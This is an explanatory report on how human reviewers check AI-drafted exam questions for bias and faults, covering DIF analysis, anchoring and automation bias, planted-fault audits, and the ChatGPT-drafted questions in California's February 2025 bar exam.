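The choice of groups matters as much as the equation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) reports a DIF analysis of exam items written by a language model, in which the two groups were the stronger and weaker halves of the class. Since the equation already accounts for ability, this comparison can't show whether an item disadvantages women or people from a particular country. One of the two flagged items had a gap of 76.61 in log-odds, which would multiply the odds of a correct answer by more than 10^33. An estimate that extreme usually means the estimation failed, for instance because one group gave too few wrong answers. A statement that a test "passed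 a DIF analysis" therefore means little without the groups compared and their sizes.

DIF also does not prove that an item is unfair. An English item that uses the word "hospital" might favour Spanish speakers, whose language has the same word, but knowing the word is part of knowing English. According to its technical manual, Duolingo has psychometricians and subject-matter experts examine flagged items together. They keep an item with significant DIF if they consider it fair and relevant to the construct, and they revise or retire one with large DIF that nobody can justify. Experts are therefore needed after the statistical analysis, even if they failed to predict its result.

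The same manual describes testing background variables both separately and jointly, which helps avoid false conclusions. If the cricket item favours Indian test takers, and most of the Indians in the sample are men, a comparison by gender alone could make the item look biased against women. Including nationality in the analysis would probably remove this apparent bias. Duolingo's analysts also look at combinations, such as gender within each age group, and check whether screen size affects results on items with images.

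### Biases found in AI drafts

Research outside testing supports the first premise, that models reproduce the biases in their training text. Lambert and Jones, in *STEM item generation*, cite research finding that GPT-3's stories had more male than female characters and followed gender stereotypes. They call this algorithmic bias and distinguish it from test bias, which they define as a test predicting outcomes less well for some groups than for others. A reading test whose passages are full of male engineers would be evidence of algorithmic bias, but women might still do as well on it as men of equal ability. The premise can therefore be true even if the bias affects nobody's score.

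Lambert and Jones entered the same prompts into ChatGPT (GPT-4o) from three users' accounts and generated 100 biology items per condition. When they asked for culturally relevant items, the model often added a token mention of a culture to an otherwise ordinary question. Its interpretation of "culture" also varied with the user's earlier queries. Two item writers using the same prompt could therefore receive differently skewed drafts, and neither could tell from the prompt. A test maker can avoid this problem by turning off stored history.

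Two medical studies describe biases that reviewers found in drafts for real or realistic exams. Klang, Portugez and colleagues (2023), in *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations*, had GPT-4 write 210 questions modelled on an existing exam. Five specialists, one from each field covered, reviewed the questions without knowing where they came from. Three questions gave an age that didn't fit the case, including one that described a 38-year-old woman as postmenopausal. Another described a man with abdominal pain and listed a ruptured ovarian cyst and an ectopic pregnancy among the four possible diagnoses. A question on Lyme disease described a child with a typical rash but didn't mention travel to a region where the disease occurs.

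Most of the errors that Klang and colleagues call age-sensitive, gender-sensitive and geographically sensitive are better described as medical mistakes than as unfairness to groups of people. The two impossible diagnoses make the question about the man easier for everyone, since any medical student can rule them out. The Lyme question comes closest to favouring some test takers, because students who trained where the disease is common may think of it sooner, but recognising Lyme disease may be part of what the exam should test. No students answered the questions, so the study provides no evidence of DIF. Newer models are also much less likely to make errors about age and sex.

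The bias in the second study is subtler. In *Can students identify AI?*, Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft questions for a family medicine exam at Saarland University in Germany. Some of the distractors had family doctors referring patients to other specialists for an abdominal ultrasound, which German family doctors commonly do themselves. This happened even though the models had received the whole course curriculum and its learning materials. Vogt and colleagues suggest that gaps in training data can produce such biases, but they didn't trace the source of this one.

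That distractor harms the exam's content because it teaches and tests too narrow a view of what family doctors can do. No test taker would feel insulted by it, and it may not have favoured any group. The panel that noticed it consisted of lecturers, teaching coordinators and medical education experts, and the project was based in a family medicine department. The panel accepted 36 of the 44 drafts, often with small changes to fit German practice. The paper doesn't report how many drafts underrated family doctors, so the share the panel caught is unknown.

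### Whether reviewers can recognise DIF

These cases support the second premise for faults that a qualified person can see on the page, but the premise is much weaker for DIF. In 2023 Duolingo's researchers compared human-written and AI-generated items from the company's English test, all of which had passed a human fairness review. The two sets had similar amounts of DIF overall, although the amounts differed for certain groups of test takers. The researchers concluded that reviewers can't identify every bias in advance, whether a person or an AI wrote the item.

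That conclusion is sound, because some DIF remained in both sets after review. But the study can't show how much DIF the review removed. Suppose 10% of human-written drafts and 20% of AI drafts had DIF at first, and review brought both down to 8%. The final comparison would look the same as if both had started at 8% and review had removed none. A test maker would have to pretest some drafts that had skipped fairness review, after removing anything plainly offensive, to tell these possibilities apart. The analysis also covered only uniform DIF, the b2 in the equation, so it could have missed items on which the gap between groups changes with ability.

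Two years later, Duolingo's researchers tested the reviewers' predictions. Jacqueline Church, Will Belzak, Yigal Attali and Yena Park presented the study at a language-testing conference in Bangkok in 2025. According to Duolingo's summary, they compared trained reviewers' judgements of items with the results of logistic regression, using overall test scores to match people of equal ability. Reviewers detected DIF between men and women more easily than DIF between nationalities, and items with images were slightly easier to judge than other items. The researchers thought that people around the world are more aware of gender-related fairness issues, and that pictures may offer more intuitive clues.

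One writing prompt about academic preferences favoured Chinese test takers. Church said "it wasn't something we would have flagged as problematic". Duolingo doesn't explain the advantage. Chinese test takers may have practised similar essay topics at school, in which case even a very careful reading of the prompt might not have revealed the problem. The scoring could also be the cause, since software grades the essays. Burstein and colleagues describe separate checks on whether the scoring software gives different scores to equally good answers depending on the test taker's gender or first language.

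The summary gives no detection rates, so "more easily" could describe a large difference or a tiny one. It also omits the false-alarm rate, which is just as important. If 50 of 1,000 items have DIF, reviewers who flag one item in ten at random will catch about five of them, along with about 95 items without DIF. Reviewers show skill only if they flag a clearly larger share of the items with DIF than of the others. Until Duolingo publishes both rates, the study supports only the conclusion that trained reviewers miss some DIF and seem to find some kinds harder to detect than others.

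The fairness argument therefore needs a narrower second premise. Experts can recognise upsetting content and many references that assume particular knowledge, and removing this material probably prevents some DIF. But an organisation that relies on review alone has little basis for claiming that its items work equally well for every group.

### Who sits on the panel

Duolingo's researchers responded to both results by recommending more diverse reviewers, and after the 2025 study they also recommended better training. The Eras Tour question shows why diversity matters. Everyone on a panel of young Americans might know the reference and see nothing wrong, but one reviewer who had never heard of it would spot the problem at once.

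A diverse panel can still represent only a small part of a worldwide test population. Duolingo has had test takers in at least 207 countries and territories and has at least two people review each item, so nearly every nationality will be missing from any given review. Rotating reviewers between batches would let more backgrounds influence the guidelines over time, though not the verdict on a particular item. One Chinese reviewer also can't speak for every Chinese test taker, since someone from a wealthy part of Shanghai may know little about what is familiar in a farming village.

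The Saarland case shows that professional background matters too. A panel of radiologists from many countries might have seen nothing odd about sending patients to a specialist for ultrasound. For a licensing exam, a test maker might therefore choose reviewers from different kinds of workplace as well as different nationalities, genders and age groups.

Making review panels more diverse is plausible advice, but it still needs testing. A test maker could give a uniform panel and a mixed one the same items, with DIF results already known, and compare how many DIF items each panel catches and how many false alarms it raises. Such a study would also show whether reviewers are better at spotting items that disadvantage their own group than items that favour it. Items that favour their own group may be harder for reviewers to notice, because a question that suits them probably just seems like a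 good one.

Reviewers can also disagree about what fairness requires. ETS removed the cultural reference from the concert question, which makes sense if the aim is to measure only English. Lambert and Jones draw instead on culturally responsive assessment. Its supporters argue that supposedly neutral items often reflect their writers' assumptions, and they want students to see their own lives and knowledge in a test. A panel with this aim might keep a local reference that ETS would delete, at least in a classroom test for students familiar with it.

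For an international exam, the neutral approach is easier to defend, because a detail that puts one group at ease may confuse another. Familiar content could also have unwanted effects on the people it is meant to help. In another Duolingo study at the Bangkok conference, pictures adapted to test takers' own cultures had a small but statistically significant effect on how they perceived a writing prompt. Ramsey Cardwell, a researcher at the company, suggested in the discussion afterwards that people who connect deeply with an image but lack the English to describe it might drift off topic. Test makers should tell reviewers which approach to apply before they start, because otherwise two careful reviewers could give opposite verdicts on the same item.

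### Bias that a DIF analysis can miss

Even if reviewers can't predict DIF reliably, statistics can't always replace them, because DIF analysis needs enough people from each group. Items in Duolingo's 2022 pilot had an average of 425 responses. If 5% of those came from one country, each item would have about 21 responses from that country. Even with DIF as large as in the cricket example, where 60% of one group and 40% of the other answer correctly at average ability, the chance of a statistically significant result would be only a little over one in three. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,300 responses per item, or about 5,200 if the gap in log-odds were half as large.

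Live tests can collect that many responses for popular items, but smaller programmes may never do so. In an exam the size of Saarland's, which had 119 students, a test maker can compare men and women only roughly and can say almost nothing about students from a particular country. Combining several years of data helps if the items stay the same. For small groups, a reviewer's judgement may be the only evidence available before the exam, which is a reason to choose reviewers carefully even though their predictions are imperfect.

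Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a test maker compares ten pairs of groups on each of 1,000 perfectly fair items, about 500 of the 10,000 comparisons will be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Analysts therefore often also require a minimum effect size. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* set the minimum at 0.6 in log-odds, and Duolingo keeps items with minor DIF if they don't unduly affect scores. A minimum prevents needless deletions, but small effects in the same direction can add up. An effect of 0.1 in log-odds lowers a 50% chance of a correct answer by about 2.5 percentage points. Across 40 such items, a person would get one fewer right on average.

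DIF analysis also has difficulty detecting a bias that affects the whole test. Suppose all 100 questions in an English test assume some familiarity with American university life, and every member of group B gets ten fewer right as a result. A person in group B who should have scored 70 scores 60. The analysis matches that person with someone in group A who also scored 60 but whose English is worse. People matched this way do equally well, on average, on every item, so none of the items has DIF even though the test is unfair to group B.

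AI drafting may make this kind of bias more likely. Twenty human writers would probably bring somewhat different assumptions to their questions, whereas thousands of drafts from one model and one prompt could all share the same assumption. A reviewer who reads items one at a time may not notice, because a single passage set on an American campus is fine. A reviewer who reads 40 passages together is much more likely to notice that 30 of them are set on American campuses.

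Evidence from outside the test can also help. If students from group B later get better university grades than students from group A with the same English scores, the test may be underestimating group B. Grades depend on much more than English and can be biased too, so a test maker would want to see the same pattern at several universities before drawing that conclusion.

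## Why faults in plausible drafts are missed

The IEA (2025), the association that runs TIMSS, lists repeated answer options, imprecise terms and unsuitable style among the problems in GPT-4o's items. A careful reader would notice most of these. Faults are harder to see when the draft is plausible. A qualified reviewer can read a faulty draft twice and still approve it, because its grammar is sound, its options match in style, and the question resembles hundreds of good ones.

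### Four faults that reading may not reveal

The drafts in this table are invented.

| Draft | Marked key | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| A driver goes to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole journey? A. 45 km/h B. 48 km/h C. 50 km/h D. 52 km/h | C | Wrong key: the answer is 48 km/h |
| Which sentence uses the apostrophe correctly? A. The dogs' bowls are empty. B. The dog's bowls are empty. C. The dogs bowl's are empty. D. The dogs bowls' are empty. | A | Second defensible answer: B is right too if one dog has several bowls |
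| A rescuer working alone gives CPR to an adult. How many chest compressions should come before each pair of breaths? A. 5 B. 15 C. 30 D. 50 | B | Outdated practice: guidelines changed from 15 to 30 in 2005 |
| (After a reading passage about life at sea) According to the passage, why did ships carry lemons? A. To prevent scurvy B. To clean the decks C. To trade for water D. To keep rats away | A | Answerable without the tested skill: many people know this without reading the passage |

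Each fault needs a different check. A reviewer who works out the driver's speed will find that the key is wrong. If the town is 120 km away, the journey takes two hours out and three hours back, and 240 km in five hours is 48 km/h. Solving the apostrophe item may not reveal its fault, because a reviewer who pictures several dogs will choose A, see that the key agrees and move on. Someone has to try to defend each distractor. For the CPR item, the reviewer needs the current guideline, because one who trained before 2005 might confirm the old answer from memory. The lemon item has a correct key and three wrong distractors, so to find its fault someone has to answer it with the passage covered.

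Real drafts have similar problems. One pathologist in the study by Ould Ismail and colleagues noted that "two answer choices were potentially correct", and another discarded a question because newer guidelines were changing the recommended practice. Reid, French and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education*, also warn that a model's errors may be subtle, so they want experts to check each item rigorously.

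### Fluency taken for accuracy

People may take good writing as a sign that the content is right. This can mislead reviewers only if faulty drafts are as well written as correct ones, and there is good evidence that they can be. *QUEST-AI* (Bedi, Fleming and colleagues, 2024) mixed 50 questions that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the US medical licensing exam with 50 of the exam's public sample questions. Three physicians and two medical students answered all 100 and guessed which ones GPT-4 had written. They guessed correctly 51.8% of the time, which is close to chance, and test takers elsewhere have done no better.

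Three physicians then checked the 50 AI questions, using any reference works they liked. Eighteen questions (36%) were judged incorrect by at least one of them. Nine had more than one correct answer, six had the wrong key and three had no correct answer. All the reported faults were in the answers, although the physicians could also have cited a faulty stem.

The physicians took an average of 3.21 minutes per question, so people who are looking for such faults can find many of them quickly. The number of faults that all three physicians missed is unknown. They didn't check the 50 human-written questions in the same way, so the 36% can't be compared with a rate for human-written questions. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4.

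None of this proves that fluency causes reviewers to miss faults. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes people trust a model too much, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. In the *Looks good on paper* project, 109 university lecturers judged AI-written items to be broadly similar in quality to human-written ones, yet the AI-written exams were psychometrically weaker. This fits the idea, but experts are also poor at predicting item statistics for human-written items.

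### Anchoring on the supplied key

A draft usually reaches the reviewer with its key marked. Someone who sees 50 km/h marked as correct may look for a way to get 50, and the average of 60 and 40 easily comes to mind. Psychologists call this anchoring. When people see an answer first, their own judgement shifts towards it, whoever supplied it.

The best evidence comes from scoring rather than item review. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were right. Each teacher was randomly assigned an exercise with either four right answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the suggestion too harsh, or one right answer, which made the fair mark 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they attributed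 the 5 to a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would be three points from the fair mark. When the suggestion came from a colleague, teachers were off by about 1.4 points on average in the harsh case and 1.9 in the lenient case, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. The AI label increased the error by 0.3 points (22%) in the harsh case and made no significant difference in the lenient case. The suggested mark therefore seems to have mattered more than its source.

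That comparison needs caution because no group of teachers marked the exercise without a suggestion, so part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement about what mark an exercise deserves. The teachers were also filling in an online survey, for which the researchers gave 50 cents to charity, and might take more care with their own pupils. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who overlook visible grading errors are even less likely to detect subtle flaws in teaching material written by AI. This is a reasonable guess, since item reviewers have no list of correct options. But the researchers also accept that a less clear-cut task might make people think more independently.

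### Automation bias

In the Greek experiment, only the extra 0.3 points under the AI label count as automation bias. Other studies have found much larger effects, but they compare wrong machine advice with correct advice. Their figures therefore also include anchoring.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating they thought came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell by nearly half, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

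*When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) reports a test of how Duolingo's own proctors respond to false alarms from software. They watch recordings of its English test for signs of cheating. One of the company's models analyses typing rhythm to flag test takers who may be copying from another source, and a proctor then looks for evidence in the recording. The researchers added fake flags to 170 sessions in which neither the model nor the proctors had found misconduct, then put the sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The proctors rejected only 50% of the fake flags.

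Proctors rejected 68% of the false warnings about test takers from the United States, Canada and France, 40% of those about Indian test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. The groups had only 15 to 28 people each, so these figures are imprecise, but the gap between the Western and Chinese groups was statistically significant. A false warning may be more convincing when it matches what the proctor already expects. If item review works the same way, reviewers are most likely to miss a wrong key when it agrees with a belief many of them share.

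Experts don't always defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias had experts do tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. An experienced law professor who reviews contract questions is therefore likely to defer less than an online worker, though the proctors were also trained and doing their normal job.

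### Rare faults and fatigue

As drafts improve, reviewers find errors less often. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, a tutoring model. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts. One of the five was a friendly, well-formed question asking whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. The only error was the 2, which the tutor changed to a 3.

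It is hard to stay alert for a fault like that after 700 good messages. The count of five includes only errors the tutors flagged, so it would be the same if they had missed another 20.

Fatigue is the least studied of the four explanations. Sterz and colleagues list it as a threat to effective oversight, but none of the experiments in this section measured how accuracy changes over a long day of review. Goulas and colleagues say that time pressure and fatigue could make people rely on AI more or could prompt stronger judgement of their own, but they did not test either possibility.

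### Whether anyone has tested item reviewers

To test directly how well reviewers catch faults, researchers would put known faults into some AI-drafted items, give all the items to qualified reviewers who didn't know which were faulty, and count the faults they caught and the sound items they rejected. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. A researcher who co-wrote the Greek study says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people usually assume human oversight works and seldom test it.

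The closest study is probably one by Menze and colleagues, described by Moore and Diana (2026) in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*. Nineteen teachers produced 152 items, and the items they wrote with AI support had more writing flaws. In the study's title, Menze and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. Moore and Diana are not convinced, because the teachers did the tasks in a fixed order, chose whether to edit, and had their flaws counted by imperfect software. Teachers who were tired by the second task, or who edited only the worst drafts, could have produced the same result without trusting the AI too much.

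Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos, then saw the AI's scores and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had shifted some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Given one altered score and one accurate score picked at random, the raters' level of agreement would identify the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The conditions were favourable because the raters had instructions to verify the scores rather than copy them, and the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the scores. Item reviewers who find a fault in only one of every 20 or 50 drafts would probably do worse.

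### What one reviewer lets through

Nobody has published detection rates for item reviewers, so the effect of missed faults can only be estimated from assumed rates. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 15% are faulty, and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer then accepts 45 of the 150 faulty drafts and 765 of the 850 sound ones, so 5.6% of the 810 accepted items are faulty. A 200-question exam drawn from these items would have about 11 faulty questions before pretesting. Some faulty questions did reach candidates in California in February 2025.

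This reviewer rejects 190 drafts (19%), close to the 18.2% that the panel in Vogt and colleagues' study removed. But rejecting 19% of the drafts at random would also leave 810 items, and about 122 of those (15%) would be faulty, the same share as before the review.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates reads the 810 accepted items. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second accepts, on average, 30% of the 45 faulty items (13.5) and 90% of the 765 sound ones (688.5). The faulty share falls to 13.5/702 = 1.9%.

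But reviewers with similar training often make the same mistakes. Suppose that neither reviewer can see 30 of the 150 faults, perhaps because they learned the same outdated rule. Each catches 105 of the other 120, so each still detects 70% of all the faults. The first reviewer misses those 30 and 15 others. The second catches 13 of the 15 and none of the 30.

| Accepted after | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
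|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45 | 765 | 5.6% |
| Two independent reviewers | 13.5 | 688.5 | 1.9% |
| Two reviewers with shared blind spots | 31.9 | 688.5 | 4.4% |
| Three reviewers with shared blind spots | 30.2 | 619.7 | 4.7% |

When reviewers share blind spots, the third makes the result slightly worse, because they can catch almost none of the remaining faults but still reject a tenth of the sound items. Replacing the second reviewer with someone who catches 70% of every kind of fault, including those 30, would help more. It would bring the share down to 1.9%, even though the new reviewer is no more accurate overall than the old one.

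If drafts improve so that only 1% of the 1,000 are faulty, the same reviewer rejects seven faulty items and 99 sound ones. Only three faulty items remain among the 894 accepted, but about 93% of the reviewer's objections are mistaken, compared with 45% when the drafts were worse. If colleagues keep overruling those objections, the reviewer may well stop raising them.

Real reviewers also differ far more than this example assumes. In *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment* (Afrin, Ha and colleagues, 2025), ten physicians with experience of writing exam questions judged 512 GPT-4 drafts for NBME, two physicians to each draft. They decided whether each draft was a helpful starting point that needed only minor changes. The strictest physician accepted 47.1% of the drafts they judged and the most lenient 88.8%, though they judged different topics and some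 topics may have had better drafts. Of the 232 drafts that at least one physician rejected, both rejected only 68. With a single reviewer, whether each of the other 164 was accepted would have depended on which physician reviewed it.

### Drafts by people mislead too

Much of this also applies to human writers. Reid and colleagues cite research that found significant flaws in up to 85% of questions by experienced educators, and in 70% of those in a Spanish exam for entry to medical specialties. The Hong Kong study by Law and colleagues found factual errors in 6% of the AI items and 4% of the human ones, and writing flaws in 37% and 35% respectively. Three instructors surveyed for *Tell Me Who Your Students Are* (2025) rated human-written questions slightly lower than AI ones on whether they had correct answers.

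These rates vary so much partly because researchers count different things. The 85% includes breaches of writing rules that leave the answer correct, such as a grammatical clue to the key. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* looked at six years of real exams and counted only the faults that somebody noticed. It found that only 0.6% of the items needed correction, most often because they had several correct answers or the wrong key.

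Careful review is warranted even if models make no more mistakes than people, because their drafts differ from human ones in two ways that matter more. First, clumsy writing in a human draft is sometimes a useful warning, since a person who hurried the stem may have hurried the options too. The AI items in the Hong Kong study had no language mistakes, so a reviewer of such drafts loses that warning, though nobody seems to have measured how useful it was. Second, a model's options may reach the reviewer without anyone having worked through them.

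A test maker could reasonably apply the same stricter review to AI-generated and human-written drafts. Reviewing each human-written item would cost more, but experts write far fewer items than AI generates.

### Changing how reviewers work

The obvious remedy for anchoring is to hide the key until the reviewer has solved the item and recorded an answer. Any mismatch then goes to discussion. This should work well for the driver's speed, but it is weaker against a second correct answer unless several people answer separately and some of them choose B. The EduPanel raters worked in a similar order, scoring each video before they saw the AI's score. After they saw it, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the scores that the researchers had not altered. The benefit of this order is unproven, however, because Dong and colleagues had no group that saw the AI's score first, and they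 had consulted the AI's comments when they set the correct scores.

A reviewer's agreement with the key is also weaker evidence that the key is correct than it seems. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence when they were not. If a reviewer remembers 15 compressions from an old manual, and the AI took its key of 15 from the same manual, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the manual itself.

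Hiding a draft's source is easy, and QUEST-AI suggests that reviewers wouldn't guess it, but the Greek experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit. Without the AI label, the harsh marks would have been 0.3 points closer to fair, and most of the error would have remained. Hiding the source also has a drawback, because a reviewer who knows that no expert has yet worked through a draft's options has a good reason to do so. It makes most sense in studies that compare human and AI items, where knowing the source could bias the ratings.

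Planting known faults is the only remedy here that also measures how often reviewers miss faults. Duolingo already mixes items with known verdicts into its reviewers' work, and its proctor study shows that a test maker can do this without the reviewers noticing. The planted faults have to be hard enough to reveal weak reviewing. According to ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a talk by Duolingo staff, the proctors who accepted half of the fake warnings consistently scored above 90% on their routine accuracy checks. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), AI systems too easily found the first 100 errors planted in scientific papers, and making better ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For test items, real faults that earlier reviewers missed and pretesting exposed would be a good source of planted faults.

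A test maker needs a fair number of planted faults to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The set should also include sound items, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every fault. Someone has to keep a reliable list of the planted items so that none ends up in an exam.

Reviewers who must write down their reasons have to check each option, which they can skip when approving quickly. For the apostrophe item, the reviewer would have to explain why "The dog's bowls are empty" is wrong, and would find that it is correct. Reviewers should give reasons for approvals as well as rejections. If explaining each of three distractors takes 30 seconds, 1,000 drafts would add 25 hours to the about 54 hours that review takes at the pace of the QUEST-AI physicians.

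The evidence for this remedy is indirect but encouraging. After the first proctor experiment, Duolingo changed its guidelines so that proctors could uphold a warning only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the recording. It also removed irregular typing, which the software is supposed to detect, from the list of evidence. In a second experiment with 170 new sessions, proctors rejected 71% of the fake warnings, up from 50%. They also rejected 13% of the genuine warnings, up from 9%, and nobody knows how many of those rejections were correct. The two experiments were months apart and used different sessions, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed. Belzak and colleagues point out that more sceptical reviewers can also dismiss valid warnings. In item review, the equivalent would be rejecting more sound drafts, which is easier to accept than a false accusation of cheating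 or a wrong key in a licensing exam.

Independent reviewers reduce the number of missed faults only if they are independent in practice. They should record their verdicts before they talk to each other. ETS's reviewers don't quite do this, since each typically consults the previous one. Reviewers should also differ in ways that matter for the subject, such as where and how recently they trained.

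If both reviewers read all the drafts, their overlap can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. In the independent case above, each finds 105 real faults, and about 74 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 70% of the first one's faults, so probably finds about 70% of all faults, for an estimated total of 105/0.7 = 150. Together they have found about 136, so about 14 remain. If they share blind spots, the overlap rises to about 92. The second reviewer then seems to catch 88% of all faults, and the estimated total drops to 120 because it leaves out the 30 faults that neither can see. High agreement between two reviewers with the same background is therefore a reason to give some of the items to a third person with a different background.

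## The February 2025 California bar exam

Software caused most of the problems with California's February 2025 bar exam. More than half of the candidates who answered a survey said the exam platform had crashed or frozen. Scoring adjustments to make up for such problems raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%. But the exam also included 29 multiple-choice questions that ChatGPT had drafted, and the public record of their review is unusually full.

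Much of that record is in the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), an inquiry that state law required. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers and runs the exam, had given its own account in an April 2025 petition, *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score*.

### How ChatGPT came to draft questions

California had long used NCBE's Multistate Bar Examination for the multiple-choice half of its exam. The State Bar needed new questions because it wanted to cut costs by letting candidates sit the exam remotely, which NCBE doesn't allow. In August 2024 it signed a contract with Kaplan, a company better known for exam preparation. That left six months to write and check 200 questions, a process that can take NCBE three years.

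The contract named seven subjects but not the topics within them. For contracts, criminal law and torts, the State Bar planned to use questions from the bank for its first-year law students' exam. That exam leaves out some topics the bar exam covers, and staff noticed this only in October, when they began working out how many questions each topic needed. They assumed Kaplan had no time to fill the gap, so on 30 October they asked ACS Ventures, the contractor that analysed the State Bar's exam statistics, to do it.

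ACS had already written some questions for a November trial exam. It had recommended trying out 49 questions, but Kaplan's contract provided for only 35, so in September staff asked ACS for the other 14. The February exam used 11 of those 14, along with 18 new ones.

Both times, ACS drafted the questions with ChatGPT. According to the State Bar of California, ACS edited the February drafts to give them a standard structure but didn't check whether they were legally accurate, biased or at the right level for a new lawyer. As far as the record shows, no lawyer had worked through the answer options before these drafts reached the review panels.

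Kaplan's contract would have prohibited this. It required people to "conceive, execute, and actually form the elements of authorship", and it allowed AI only to improve work a person had already created. Kaplan also had to disclose any use of AI before delivery. ACS's contract, signed in December 2023 for statistical services, had no such terms. Staff relied on a clause about additional research and advice, and an amendment in November 2024 raised ACS's fee without mentioning question writing or AI.

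The authorship clause would not have guaranteed better questions, because a person can also write a wrong answer key. The clause refers to US Copyright Office guidance, so it was probably meant at least partly to secure ownership. The duty to disclose might have helped more, because the State Bar could then have decided how much extra checking the drafts needed.

### Review before the exam

The State Bar's process had the same main steps as NCBE's, but with far fewer people and much less time.

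| | NCBE | State Bar, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to develop questions | Up to three years | Six months |
| Panels | A committee of legal experts for each subject | 17 panellists for all subjects |
| Independent experts | 14, two for each subject | One for all seven subjects |
| Pretesting | Every question, before it counts | 35 of the 200 questions |
| Unscored questions | 25, chosen before the exam | 29, chosen after the exam |

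ACS ran the panels, which consisted mainly of law school staff and recently licensed lawyers. One panellist's licence was inactive. The panellists judged each question's topic, accuracy, level and freedom from bias without knowing who had written it. Staff found them largely through their own contacts and had no written criteria for choosing them, although under the *Standards*, test makers should document how they select experts.

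The State Bar of California said it wanted at most seven lawyers from each category and feared that a public call would attract too many. When it advertised for subject-matter experts in the spring of 2025, more than 110 law teachers applied in just over a week. This response supports its concern about numbers, but also suggests that it could have found more than one expert for the February exam.

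That one expert edited the questions in eight batches, but 23 questions from the November trial skipped this step. The State Bar wanted to use them as benchmarks for the rest, so it left them unedited to keep their statistics valid. That is a good reason not to reword a question, but the expert could still have read them and rejected any that misstated the law. Staff told the auditor there was no time for this. The expert later judged that two of the 23 might be legally wrong, although they had been among the best-performing questions in the trial.

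The expert finally read all 200 questions 12 days before the exam. He found that 60 needed small corrections to wording or grammar and that another six might be legally inaccurate. By then the State Bar had printed the papers and loaded the questions onto the exam platform, so it made no changes. Effective oversight requires both the knowledge to recognise a problem and the power to keep it out of the exam, and the expert had only the knowledge. The State Bar told the court that at least one expert had reviewed each question before the exam, but for 23 questions this last reading was the only expert review.

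Pretesting also came too late to affect the most important decision, which was whether to return to the old exam. The State Bar had until 1 November to order NCBE's questions as a fallback, but the trial did not begin until 8 November.

### How the questions performed

After the exam, ACS flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, discriminated poorly, or had fewer than three options chosen by at least 5% of candidates. The table combines the auditor's figures with those in the petition and in ACS's analysis, which is part of the State Bar of California's *Appendix of Exhibits in Support of Request*.

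| | ACS, using ChatGPT | Kaplan | First-year exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the exam | 29 | 117 | 54 |
| Flagged for performance | 13 (45%) | 19 (16%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative discrimination | 6 (21%) | 9 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Possible legal inaccuracy | 0 | 4 (3%) | 2 (4%) |
| Removed from scoring | 6 (21%) | 17 (15%) | 6 (11%) |
| Average discrimination, all questions | .13 | .19 | .18 |
| Average discrimination, scored questions | .18 | .21 | .19 |

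The number of flagged questions depends on the thresholds ACS used. Its analysis gives targets of 30 to 80% correct answers and discrimination above .10. Under those targets and the rule about options, 20 of the 29 AI questions should have been flagged, but ACS flagged only 13, so it seems to have applied looser limits. The State Bar published individual statistics for the AI questions but not for most of the others, so outsiders can't redo the comparison. Negative discrimination is a clearer measure, and its rate among the AI questions was two and a half times the rate among Kaplan's. On one AI question, 28% of candidates chose the key and 58% chose another option, which can be a sign that the key is wrong.

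Seven of the flagged AI questions still counted towards scores. The State Bar kept flagged questions if it needed them to cover the subject and they did not lower the exam's reliability. Staff had noticed the gap so late that they had few other questions on the topics ACS had covered.

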